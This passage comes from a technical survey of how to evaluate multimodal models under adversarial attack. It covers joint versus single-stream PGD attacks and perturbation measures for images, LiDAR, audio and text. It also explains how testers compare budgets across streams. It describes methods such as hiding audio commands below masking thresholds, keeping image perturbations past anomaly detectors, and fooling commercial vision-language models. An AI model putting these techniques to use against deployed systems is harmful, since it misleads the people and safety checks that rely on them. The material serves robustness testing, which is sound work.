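cos(g_u, G) × ‖g_u‖ / (sum of all users' gradient lengths)

where g_u is that user's gradient in the stream and G is the total. They then compared the highest-scoring users for the picture with those for the text. The overlap, measured as the number of users in both groups divided by the number in either, averaged between 0.262 and 0.575 across three product categories and two models. For two groups of 100 users, that means about 42 to 73 shared members. The groups clearly differ, though "largely distinct", as Xian and colleagues put it, is too strong for the upper end.

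They call this a gradient mismatch and correct it by rewarding the attack when the picture and text gradients point the same way. The correction made little difference to the attack. For baby products on the simpler model, PGD raised the share of users shown the product from 0.667% to 4.111% without the correction and to 4.143% with it. In all six tests, the correction increased the gain from PGD by less than 2%.

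The small effect makes sense for small perturbations. According to the approximation in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, the loss rises by the sum of each stream's gradient length times its budget, which doesn't depend on the angle between the gradients. The angle can matter only for larger perturbations, when a change in one stream alters the effect of a change in the other, as in the example with the product of two features.

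The correction sometimes mattered much more in adversarial training. For clothing on the simpler model, PGD increased the product's exposure by 898.38% after ordinary joint training, but by only 27.70% after training with aligned gradients. The differences were much smaller on the second model. Since alignment barely strengthens the attack, stronger training examples may not fully explain the improvement. The attack comparison involves two joint attacks, so it doesn't show whether the mismatch ever makes a joint attack weaker than a single-source one.

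### Checks for a joint attack

The simplest check is to run every single-source attack alongside the joint attack and compare the results input by input. The joint attack can break more inputs overall and still miss some that a single-source attack breaks. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, the image attack breaks 60 and the joint attack breaks 66, but the joint attack misses 5 of the 60. An attacker with access to both streams can break at least 71. Testers should therefore count an input as robust only if it survived every attack.

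The comparison must also use the same measure of success for each attack. In Chen and Ghadiyaram's tests on questions about sound, conflicting speech and text together made Qwen2.5-Omni-7B give a particular wrong answer less often than conflicting text alone did, but they lowered its accuracy by 29.89 points, compared with 13.20 for text alone.

Passing the ordering check doesn't prove that an attack is strong. On ALBEF, the separate joint attack passes, with 65.69% success against 52.45% for attacking the image alone, but Set-level Guidance Attack reaches 97.24% with the same limits on pixels and words.

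A tester can keep a joint attack from looking weaker than a single-stream one by starting it from the best single-stream perturbation and saving the most damaging pair found at any point, since a later PGD step can weaken the attack. In the two-feature example, the image-only attack gives a product of −0.5. If the attacker starts there and optimises the text, the text feature rises to 2.5 and the product falls to −1.25.

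A joint attack can also fail when it changes all streams at each step (simultaneous optimisation) instead of one at a time (alternating optimisation). In the same example, simultaneous steps of 0.3 from the clean pair lower both features together, from 1 to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. Both gradients then change sign, and the features go back to 0.1. The attack keeps moving between 0.1 and −0.2 and never makes the model wrong, although either single-source attack would. Alternating optimisation avoids this cycle, but its result can depend on which stream goes first, so testers should try both orders and more than one round.

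Random restarts help for the same reason. If the simultaneous attack starts at 1.3 for the image and 0.8 for the text, the text feature becomes negative while the image feature is still positive. The two then move apart, and the product reaches −1.25 after ten steps. Each attack should get the same number of restarts and steps, or the comparison will partly measure computing time.

Finally, each stream needs its own step size. Yang and colleagues' kitchen budgets were about 0.03 for the frames and 0.8 for the sound. If a joint attack used a step of 0.003 for both, ten steps could use almost the whole video budget but less than 4% of the sound budget, so the result would be close to a video-only attack. With a step of 0.08 for both, ten steps could cover the sound budget, but every video step would exceed the entire video budget. Xian and colleagues instead set each step to an eighth of the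 stream's own budget, so ten steps are enough to reach the limit in either stream. A large step can also be a problem when only one stream is attacked. Zhou and colleagues used an image step of 1/255, equal to the total budget, which left PGD no room for fine adjustments.

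## How perturbation size is measured in images, point clouds, audio and text

One step size can't suit every stream, because each kind of data has its own units. Testers limit image changes in brightness levels, point-cloud changes in metres, sound in decibels and text in words. These limits are usually a proxy for whether anyone would notice the change, which is harder to determine. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered pictures so that commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2 gave confident answers about something the pictures did not show. In most of their cases, an attack counts as successful only if a person looking at the picture and the answer can't tell that anything is wrong.

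The right limit on perturbation size therefore depends on whether a person will see the input. People view a picture posted online, but no one checks a car's point cloud before the detector uses it.

### Images

Image files store brightness in whole levels, so image budgets come in steps of 1/255. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. Zhang and colleagues used it by default but went up to 32/255 for some pictures with prominent text, such as one of a medicine box, because the models recognized the text too well.

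Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, also used 8/255. Their attack changes a model's confidence without changing its answer. Saving an attacked image rounds each pixel value to a whole number, so a change of less than half a level disappears. Rounding erased the entire perturbation in 7,042 of their 120,000 attacked images.

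For a patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, testers limit the area and let the attacker choose any colours inside it. A 50 × 50 pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 image. This percentage doesn't show where the patch is, so the same 5% could cover a corner of sky or the whole sign. The percentage also changes with distance, because a sticker covers a quarter as many pixels from twice as far away.

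Neither measure takes account of how people see. The structural similarity index (SSIM) goes some way towards this by comparing two images, x and y, in small windows:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical images score 1. If an attacker randomly moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels, SSIM with the standard constants falls to about 0.48 in a window of flat grey sky with zero variance, but only to 0.98 in foliage with a variance of 2,000. People also notice noise more easily in sky than in foliage, but an ℓ∞ budget allows the same change per pixel in both.

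Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network as the judge. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives the formula:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w wₗ ‖φₗ(x)ₕ,w − φₗ(y)ₕ,w‖²

The network processes both images, and φₗ is its normalised feature map at layer l, with height Hₗ and width Wₗ. The formula squares the difference between the two images' feature maps at each position, averages over positions, and sums the results across layers, using weights wₗ fitted to human judgements. Identical images score 0.

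Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared their attack with two harmless edits. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has figures for larger budgets. These are the averages:

| Change to the image | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255, Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Crop of two pixels, then resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
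| Attack at 8/255, *RAID* | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Attack at 16/255, *RAID* | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Attack at 32/255, *RAID* | 0.40 | 0.47 |

By LPIPS, the 8/255 attack is about as large as the crop and eleven times as large as the compression. By SSIM, the crop is much worse than the attack, because a small shift moves every edge out of line with the original. The attack and the crop are not necessarily equally easy to spot just because their LPIPS scores are similar. Few people would notice a two-pixel crop without the original beside it, but noise can be visible in a single picture. Some attacked images also score worse than the averages, with LPIPS reaching 0.385, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't claim that their perturbations are invisible.

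LPIPS and SSIM can also give conflicting results for attacks. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports LPIPS scores of about 0.24 and 0.38 for two versions of an attack, but an SSIM of around 0.96 for both. In *RAID*, an LPIPS of 0.24 went with an SSIM of only 0.63. In the first study, JPEG compression scored well on LPIPS even though it left significant artefacts.

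SSIM and LPIPS can also disagree about colour changes. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a method that alters personal photos to stop others turning them into fake videos, makes its changes in a colour space closer to human vision. It had the worst SSIM of the six methods compared (0.80) but the third-best LPIPS. Its developers argue that SSIM penalises colour changes that people barely notice, an explanation that favours their own method.

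How an attacker distributes a fixed total change also matters. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares attacks with the same ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Capping the largest changes, for example at 8/255, spread the perturbation over more pixels and lowered its LPIPS.

### What people notice in altered images

Studies with human viewers have produced conflicting results on whether 8/255 is visible. In a survey of 330 people for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants spotted over 80% of the images altered at 8/255 and most of those at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

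The first survey made the task easier by showing participants examples of clean and altered images, then ten bird photographs in five versions each, which they could compare. The two studies also used different attacks, and an attack's design can matter as much as its budget. In a second test at 16/255, viewers in the second study picked out 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of two more.

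Those last figures rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how visible each one is. Viewers were told that exactly half of the 40 images were altered and had to choose 20, but all 40 were altered. The four rates therefore had to average 50%, however well the attacks were hidden.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a stricter test for attacks without a norm limit, such as recolouring an object. People rate how modified each image looks, and an attack is imperceptible if

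|average rating of altered images − average rating of real images| ≤ Δ

The study set the tolerance Δ at 0.2. It had 346 participants, and all six attacks failed this test. The comparison with real images matters because viewers also suspect some untouched photographs. The study also cites earlier research in which automatic measures predicted human perception poorly, so a low LPIPS is weak evidence that people won't notice an attack of this kind.

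A change that people miss may still be easy for software to detect. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on models that map pictures, sound and text to a shared set of features. An older attack changed each pixel by at most 8/255, yet four standard anomaly detectors ranked its images, on average, among about the most unusual 1% of a comparison set. The paper's new attack used the same pixel budget but kept its images' features close to those of normal images. With a detector in place, the new attack succeeded in 84% of classification attempts on average, compared with 20% for the older one.

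### Point clouds

The simplest measure for a point cloud is how far each point moves. In 2020, Wang and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 0.3 metres when they trained detectors that use a depth map, but only 0.15 metres for AVOD, which uses a bird's-eye map. Their ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately, so a point that shifts 0.3 metres along all three axes moves 0.52 metres in total.

They chose the smaller budget because a bird's-eye map preserves each point's full shift, while a depth map smooths out part of it. Suppose the laser hits the flat rear of a truck 30 metres ahead. The rear appears from above as a thin line. If the map's cells are 10 centimetres wide, points that move 30 centimetres forwards or backwards land three cells away, and the line becomes a ragged band.

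A depth map shows the scene from the camera's position, and each pixel copies its distance from the nearest laser point. The same shift changes that distance from 30 metres to 30.3, or by 1%. A sideways shift changes which pixels copy from the point, but the neighbouring points on the truck are almost equally far away, so the copied values hardly change. (At the truck's edges the protection is weaker, because a neighbouring pixel may show the road far behind.)

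A limit on movement doesn't work when the attacker adds or removes points, since a new point has no original position. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance avoid this problem by matching each point with the nearest point in the other cloud. For an original cloud P and an altered cloud Q:

Chamfer = average over p in P of (distance to nearest q) + average over q in Q of (distance to nearest p)

Hausdorff = the largest of all these nearest-point distances

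For example, take a cloud of four points in a row, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres:

| Change | Chamfer distance (m) | Hausdorff distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Every point moves 0.1 m to the right | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The last point moves 0.4 m to the right | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Every point moves 1 m to the right | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1 |
| The last point disappears | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 1 |
| A new point appears at 10 m | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 | 7 |

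Chamfer distance can be the same for a small shift of every point and a larger shift of one. Some researchers square the distances first, which gives 0.02 for the first row and 0.08 for the second, so anyone setting a Chamfer budget needs to state which version they use. In the third row, every point moves a full metre, but three of the four land exactly where another point used to be, so they add nothing to the distance.

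In real scans, which are much larger, the averaging in Chamfer distance can obscure an attack. Suppose an attacker adds a false car made of 60 points, each 5 metres from any real point, to a scan of 100,000 points. The Chamfer distance is 3 millimetres, while harmlessly shifting every point by 2 millimetres can give 4 millimetres. The Hausdorff distance for the false car is 5 metres, but a single stray point at that distance would give the same score.

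Testers can also count the points that an attacker adds or removes. This measure suits laser attacks, which can produce only a limited number of false echoes. But the effect of a given count depends on where the points are. For example, 60 added points may look like a car if they form the shape of a car's rear, but they look like noise if they are scattered over the whole scan. Removing 60 points could erase a distant pedestrian but makes little difference to a nearby truck that has thousands.

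All of these measures can also overstate a change. At ten frames a second, the one-frame LiDAR delay described earlier shifts the apparent position of a car approaching at 20 metres a second by 2 metres, although the scan looks normal.

### Audio

A digital recording is a list of samples, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each sample. In their audio tests, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.01. On a waveform with this scale, that is 1% of the maximum, which may be faint or loud depending on the recording. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures the change relative to the original sound, in decibels:

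SNR = 10 log₁₀(power of the original / power of the perturbation)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a weaker perturbation relative to the audio. If an attacker changes every sample by 0.01, speech with an average (root-mean-square) level of 0.1 has an SNR of 20 decibels. A whisper with a level of 0.01 has an SNR of 0 decibels, because the perturbation is as strong as the voice.

A single signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for a whole clip can hide noise in its quiet parts. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) used a segmental SNR, which averages the decibel values of 16-millisecond pieces. Suppose half a clip has a power of 1, the other half has a power of 0.001, and the perturbation has a power of 0.01 throughout. The ordinary SNR is 17 decibels. The two halves have SNRs of 20 and −10 decibels, so the segmental SNR is only 5 decibels.

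Segmental SNR still depends on the original audio. Eisenhofer and colleagues hid commands in music and in birdsong. Against their most heavily filtered system, successful attacks had an average segmental SNR of 1.9 decibels in music and −12.3 decibels in birdsong, even though the amount of added sound was similar and the clips sounded similarly distorted.

Decibels also don't account for the limits of hearing. People need much more sound pressure to hear very low or very high pitches than those in between. A loud tone also masks quieter sounds at nearby pitches, and the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound. Audio engineers can use these effects to calculate a masking threshold, the level below which a listener won't hear an added sound at a given pitch and moment. Audio compression uses this threshold to discard inaudible detail, and attackers can use it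 to hide a perturbation.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared this method with an ordinary attack that keeps the ℓ2 norm small. Both attacks add sound to a speech recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes a sentence of the attacker's choice. The masking attack ignores any added sound below the threshold and minimises only what lies above it. Two further versions also prepare the attack for playback through a loudspeaker in a room. Twenty-five colleagues and friends of the team then listened to the clips:

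| Clip | SNR (dB) | Rated clean (%) | Judged identical to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 82 | 90 |
| Ordinary attack | 22.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Masking attack | 7.1 | 36 | 44 |
| Ordinary attack, prepared for playback | 15.6 | 2 | not tested |
| Masking attack, prepared for playback | 3.6 | 6 | 0 |

The masking attack added about 37 times as much power, relative to the speech, as the ordinary attack, but listeners rated it clean more than twice as often. The paper's abstract says the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) improved, but its results show that it fell. A tester who required an SNR of at least 20 decibels would on average accept the ordinary attack and reject the masking attack, even though the masking attack is less audible.

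The masking attack was still often audible. Listeners rated 36% of its clips clean, compared with 82% of the originals, and when they heard an altered clip next to its original, they picked the original 80% of the time for both attacks. Each figure in the "rated clean" column is based on only 50 judgements. Simulated room echo and noise also stopped all the masking clips from producing the target sentence, unless the attack was designed to withstand them.

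Eisenhofer and colleagues ran a larger listening test, with 355 people, in which quality ratings did follow segmental SNR. They still call this measure only a rough approximation of what people hear. Decibels may be good enough to compare attacks that hide their noise in the same way, but Ettenhofer and colleagues' results show that they can be misleading when one attack uses masking and another doesn't.

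Many models receive a spectrogram instead of a waveform, so the perturbation budget may limit changes to the spectrogram rather than to the sound itself. Spectrograms usually have a logarithmic scale, on which adding a fixed amount multiplies the magnitude of the sound. Yang and colleagues applied their sound budget of 0.8 to a spectrogram. If its values were natural logarithms of the magnitude, adding 0.8 would multiply the magnitude at each frequency by about 2.2. The absolute change would be large in a loud passage and tiny in near-silence.

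An altered spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound. Its columns are computed from overlapping stretches of the recording, so changing the waveform to alter one column also alters its neighbours, while PGD on the spectrogram can change each column independently. A test that perturbs the spectrogram therefore represents an attacker who can reach the data inside the system, and it may overstate what someone with a loudspeaker could do.

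### Text

The usual measures for text are counts. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, counted in characters, tokens or words. Dividing by the length of the original gives the share changed:

share changed = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of units in the original. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues let their attack change up to 10% of the tokens, while the CLIP tests described earlier changed one token or one character.

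The effect of these limits depends heavily on the length of the text. A 10% budget allows 20 changes in a 200-token review but only half a change in a five-token prompt, so the tester has to round to nothing or to one token in five. A one-word budget, by contrast, hardly affects a long review but can replace the most important word in a short prompt.

Edit counts also don't measure changes in meaning. Changing "The brakes are now safe" to "The brakes are not safe" has an edit distance of only one character out of 23, but it reverses the meaning of the sentence. By contrast, an image has thousands of values and no single one carries a fact, so a picture of a truck still shows a truck after a small change to each value.

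To control for this, researchers often add a limit on semantic similarity. An encoder turns both sentences into lists of numbers, u and v, and the tester requires their cosine similarity to stay above a threshold:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Measuring similarity with a neural sentence encoder catches the replacement of a word by an unrelated one, but often misses a negation, because a sentence and its opposite share most of their words and their topic. Using one neural network to check an attack on another is also somewhat circular. If the two encoders are alike, an attack that shifts a sentence's features in the model without changing its meaning may also lower the measured similarity. A tester would then discard the kind of attack the test is meant to find.

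People are better judges of whether an attack has changed a text's meaning, and the available evidence is discouraging. Hou and colleagues' token-level attacks changed the meaning 56.5% of the time. At that rate, an attack with a reported success rate of 60% would have caused real model failures on only 26% of inputs. The rate of meaning changes will differ between attacks, so testers can't simply apply this correction to other results.

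Whether a change of meaning matters depends on the task. Replacing "actor" with "actress" in a film review changes a fact but not the reviewer's opinion, so the correct answer stays the same for a model that classifies opinions. The same replacement in a caption may change the correct answer for a model that matches captions to photographs. Testers therefore need people to judge both whether the sentence still means roughly the same thing and whether the correct answer has changed.

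That judgement is separate from whether anyone notices the attack. Fazlija and colleagues make the same distinction for images, requiring both that people still give the altered picture its original label and that they don't notice the alteration. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, listeners could usually hear that something was wrong with a clip, but they transcribed the original speech correctly every time. In text, a change can also go unnoticed and still alter the meaning. A reader will spot the typo in "elephnt" and still understand the word, but may not notice "not" in place of "now".

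## Ways to put different kinds of perturbation on one scale

A brightness change of 8/255, a 0.3-metre shift of a laser point and the replacement of one word have no common unit. To compare their sizes, a tester needs a conversion rate that sets how much perturbation in one stream counts as equal to a given amount in another.

Single-source and all-source tests don't need a common scale for perturbations, because only a budget-split attacker trades change in one stream for change in another. Comparing two defences at the same budgets doesn't require one either. But a claim that a model's LiDAR stream is "more vulnerable" than its camera stream does, because a large enough perturbation will break either stream.

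Testers often choose a rate without meaning to when they set the full budgets. In the earlier example, one brightness level was worth 15 centimetres, but with an image budget of 8 levels instead of 2, it would be worth 3.75 centimetres.

### The same number for every stream

The simplest choice is to use one number everywhere. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, tested three models that map several kinds of data to one shared set of features. They attacked each kind of data separately with AutoAttack, at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives accuracy (%) for two of the models at 2/255, and the share of clean accuracy that each model lost. (Event cameras record changes in brightness instead of whole frames.)

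| Data | UniBind, clean | UniBind, attacked | Share lost | LanguageBind, clean | LanguageBind, attacked | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (ImageNet) | 82.9 | 4.0 | 95 | 75.4 | 7.0 | 91 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7 | 17.0 | 51 | 43.6 | 0.6 | 99 |
| Sound | 70.6 | 7.7 | 89 | 94.7 | 10.9 | 88 |
| Thermal images | 72.9 | 8.9 | 88 | 80.3 | 21.3 | 73 |
| Point clouds | 71.8 | 0.0 | 100 | – | – | – |
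| Event camera | 12.7 | 6.2 | 51 | – | – | – |

Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual data such as sound and point clouds are especially vulnerable. Their figures support this for point clouds but not for sound, since both models lost a larger share of their accuracy on pictures than on sound. Video was among the two least affected in UniBind but the most affected in LanguageBind, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the data.

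Even the result for point clouds depends on the units. If a developer scales a 4-metre car so that its coordinates run from −1 to 1, a change of 2/255 moves a point by 1.6 centimetres. The same change moves it by 0.8 centimetres if the coordinates are in metres, and by less than a tenth of a millimetre if they are in centimetres.

Using the same number, or a similar one, can also hide a difference in what the attacker changes. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) allowed changes of up to 32/255 (about 0.13) in pictures and 0.1 in text. The text attack changed the numbers that an encoder computes from a sentence, and the changed numbers may not correspond to any sentence.

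Using the same numerical limit for every source tests only how well a model performs when an attacker may change each input value by up to the same amount, after the developer's chosen rescaling. This is useful for tracking robustness on one input stream across versions of a model.

### Size relative to the signal or to sensor noise

Dividing the perturbation by the signal removes the units, as the signal-to-noise ratio does for sound. Written with sizes instead of powers, that ratio in decibels is:

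20 log₁₀(typical size of the signal / size of the perturbation)

This ratio has an advantage for sound, where the volume is often arbitrary. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on video soundtracks, limits how much each sample can change and then rescales the altered recording to fit between −1 and 1. Rescaling changes the absolute size of the perturbation but not its ratio to the original sound.

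For other data, the answer depends heavily on what the tester counts as the signal. The following example uses assumed typical values, spreads and noise levels. "Spread" means how far values typically lie from their average within one picture, one speech recording or the set of laser points on one car.

| Change | Typical value | Below the value | Spread | Below the spread | Sensor noise | Multiple of noise |
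|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 8/255 | 0.5 | 24 dB | 0.2 | 16 dB | 2/255 | 4 |
| Speech, 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 dB | 0.1 | 20 dB | 0.001 | 10 |
| LiDAR, 0.3 m | 30 m | 40 dB | 1 m | 10 dB | 0.02 m | 15 |
| Text, one word | none | – | none | – | none | – |

The LiDAR shift looks by far the smallest relative to the typical value, but it is the largest relative to the spread, because 0.3 metres badly distorts the shape of a car. The same shift is 30 dB below the signal at 10 metres and 46 dB below it at 60 metres, although it deforms the car equally at both distances.

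The spread of the points is a better reference here because it doesn't depend on where the tester puts zero. But it does depend on which points the tester includes, and a whole street scene has a much larger spread than one car. Size relative to the signal is therefore useful mainly for data like sound, where a model should give the same output at any volume.

Comparing the perturbation with the sensor's own noise shows whether the change could pass for ordinary measurement error. In the example, the LiDAR shift is the hardest to explain as measurement error, at 15 times the noise. The tester needs to know the noise level, which varies with conditions. For example, it is higher at night for a camera and in rain for a LiDAR.

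This comparison also works value by value, so it ignores how many values the attacker can coordinate, and two perturbations that each equal one unit of sensor noise can differ greatly in strength. In a linear model with n equally weighted values, random changes mostly cancel, so a coordinated attack that moves every value by the typical size of the noise is √n times as strong as the noise. That ratio is 388 for a 224 × 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values, and 20 for a radar stream of 400 values.

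Text has no sensor noise. The nearest equivalent is perhaps people's rate of typing errors, but that is little help in measuring the size of a perturbation that replaces one correctly spelled word with another.

### Equal detectability, and whether attacks must be imperceptible

Another option is to treat two perturbations as equal if people notice them equally often. A tester could find the image budget at which half of viewers spot the change and the sound budget at which half of listeners do. This suits attacks that have to get past a human reviewer, such as a moderator who watches uploaded videos, but not attacks on a car's point cloud.

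The rate can differ between pictures because texture affects how visible a change is. *VIP* (2025), a study of attacks that hide parts of a photograph from vision-language models, uses this to explain why its attack with no fixed budget scored better on image quality than one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

The conversion rate also depends on what the tester asks people to do. Earlier researchers had garbled voice commands so that speech recognisers could process them but no listener could transcribe them. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) made new clips by the same method and set easier tasks. Listeners could tell which of two clips contained speech, complete familiar phrases and answer simple sums. These clips were far more distorted than a small perturbation, but the same clip counted as unintelligible in one test and partly intelligible in another. A tester who asks people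 to transcribe sounds but gives them a forced choice for pictures would therefore get a misleading conversion rate.

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) argues that attackers only need an altered recording to be plausible, not imperceptible. A recording is plausible if a trained listener would believe it came from an ordinary source, such as a bad phone line, even if they can hear the noise clearly.

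They tested this on systems that identify speakers by voice, as banks do. After six training examples, 119 listeners rated clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. Some attacks had a budget of 0.1, which at full strength is as loud as speech at a level of 0.1. These are the shares that listeners rated abnormal:

| Clips | Rated abnormal (%) |
|---|---|
| Genuine, chosen at random | 30.0 |
| Genuine but noisy | 46.2 |
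| Attack designed to disturb the spectrogram less, budget 0.1 | 61.8 |
| Attack that imitates another recording's features, budget 0.1 | 75.6 |
| Command hidden in a song | 93.7 |

Hiding a command well does not help if the resulting audio is out of place, as a song would be when someone logs in to a bank.

The best evidence for audible but plausible attacks comes from an ordinary gradient attack with a budget of 0.1. Listeners rated its clips normal 5 percentage points more often than the noisy genuine ones. But they were unsure about only 1.7% of its clips, against 9.2% of the noisy genuine ones, so they must also have rated the attack abnormal about 2 to 3 points more often. It could go unnoticed on a service that receives many noisy calls, but it would stand out among average recordings. The attack that protects the spectrogram did worse. According to the paper's text, it was 15 points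 below the noisy genuine clips, but the published percentages place it 15 points above them.

Automated checks are an obstacle as well as human judgement. The full spectrogram of a genuine sound has a particular symmetry. Travers and colleagues checked for this symmetry with one line of code, and could detect every attack they tested that altered the spectrogram directly.

Plausibility is a better standard than imperceptibility when people see the input but have no original to compare it with. But it doesn't give a conversion rate between kinds of perturbation, because it applies to the whole input. The sound of thunder and a picture of a clear sky are each plausible alone, but together they may seem suspicious. A tester who measures detectability in each stream separately would miss the mismatch.

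### Equal damage to a one-stream model

A tester can also let the models set the rate. This means training a separate model on each stream, attacking it with growing budgets, and finding the budget ε*_m at which its accuracy A_m has fallen by half:

A_m(ε*_m) = ½ A_m(0)

The budgets at which the single-sensor models reach this point count as equal. If a camera-only model reaches it at 2 brightness levels and a LiDAR-only model at 10 centimetres, one brightness level is equivalent to 5 centimetres.

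*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses a similar method to compare attacks on images. One comparison gives every attack a budget of 16/255 and lets the success rates differ. The other gives each attack whatever budget it needs to succeed about 50% of the time, so that a viewer can see which one disturbs the image least. Calibrating to a fixed success rate would also work for streams with different units.

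The resulting rate depends on the models as much as on the data. If the developer hardens the camera-only model so that it takes 6 levels to halve its accuracy, the value of one level falls from 5 centimetres to 1.7, although neither the camera nor the attacker has changed. The rate also depends on the amount of damage used for the comparison. Before hardening, the models in the example might lose a tenth of their accuracy at 1 level and at 2 centimetres, which would make one level worth 2 centimetres.

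The two models in the table from Liao and colleagues would give very different rates. UniBind loses about half its video accuracy at 2/255, so its half-damage budget for video is roughly 2/255. LanguageBind loses almost all of its video accuracy at that budget, so its half-damage budget must be smaller. For pictures, both models' half-damage budgets are below 2/255, the smallest change tested.

Calibrating by damage makes all streams equally vulnerable by definition, so it can't show which kind of data is more fragile, but it can show what fusion adds. If a fused model then loses far more to a camera attack than to a LiDAR attack, that is because it relies more on the camera, not because camera images are easier to attack. The HighMMT test in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* matched attack strength on internal features, so its calibration also depends on the model.

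### Equal cost to the attacker

For security, the most natural common unit is what an attack costs. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, applied this idea to tables of data, such as records of card payments. Raising a payment from $200 to $201 and switching from an Android phone to an iPhone have no common distance, and it is unclear what it would mean for either to be imperceptible. Both have a price. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the usual limit on distance with

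c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where c is the cost of turning the record x into x′ and ε is now an amount of money.

In one experiment, an attacker could change the card type, email domain and device in a set of online payment records. Averaged over three kinds of fraud detector, the attack succeeded on 45% of the records with a budget of $10, 57% with $30, and 68% with an unlimited budget.

Unlike a distance, the cost assigned to a perturbation can depend on its direction. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) models increases and decreases in a feature separately, because lowering a suspicious value can make an attack less useful to the attacker. Direction can matter for sensors too, since a person with a torch can brighten part of a camera image but can't darken it.

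The defender rarely knows the attacker's exact costs. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on those costs is enough, because a system that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher costs. But the bound has to be realistic. Models trained against a small budget still let attackers with far more to spend make large profits.

Measuring perturbations by cost alone also ignores what the attacker stands to gain. On a set of home-loan applications, training against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection against attackers who spent more on the more valuable loans. With some settings, the training increased those attackers' profit.

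Researchers who test chat models have the same difficulty comparing attacks that share no natural unit. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the computation that each attack uses. Against one model, prompts rewritten by a second language model succeeded more often within ten attempts than fixed templates did (75% against 67%), but the templates needed only about half as much computation to reach a 50% success rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates costs in dollars. It gives one estimate for an attacker who screens ideas cheaply before testing them fully and another for one who doesn't, so the cost of an attack depends partly on the attacker's skill.

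Computing time and dollars per query both leave out the cost of gaining access to a car's sensors, which may have little to do with the size of the perturbation. Suppose access to a car's camera feed costs $500, access to its LiDAR data costs $1,500, and a large change then costs no more than a small one. An attacker with $1,000 can alter the camera image fully but can't alter the LiDAR data. An attacker with $2,000 can alter both fully. At these prices, no budget forces a trade-off between 4 brightness levels in the image and 15 centimetres in the LiDAR data.

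If access is the main expense, a limit on cost therefore leads to a single-source or an all-source adversary. It leads to a budget-split adversary only if each additional change adds to the cost. Kireev and colleagues study one such case, in which someone buys likes and retweets to disguise automated Twitter accounts. A laser attack could be another, if each extra false point takes another pulse.

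### Reporting a surface instead of choosing a rate

Since each rate suits a different question, a tester can also avoid choosing one by reporting accuracy for many pairs of budgets. For two streams, let R(ε₁, ε₂) be the share of inputs that the model still gets right when an attacker may change stream 1 by up to ε₁ and stream 2 by up to ε₂. Plotted over both budgets, R is a surface whose two edges, where one budget is zero, give the single-source results. Every other point gives an all-source result.

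A sum-limited attacker can pick any point on a straight line from one edge to the other. Accuracy against this attacker is at most the lowest value of R on that line, and it may be lower because the attacker can pick a different point for each input. The conversion rate determines only the slope of the line.

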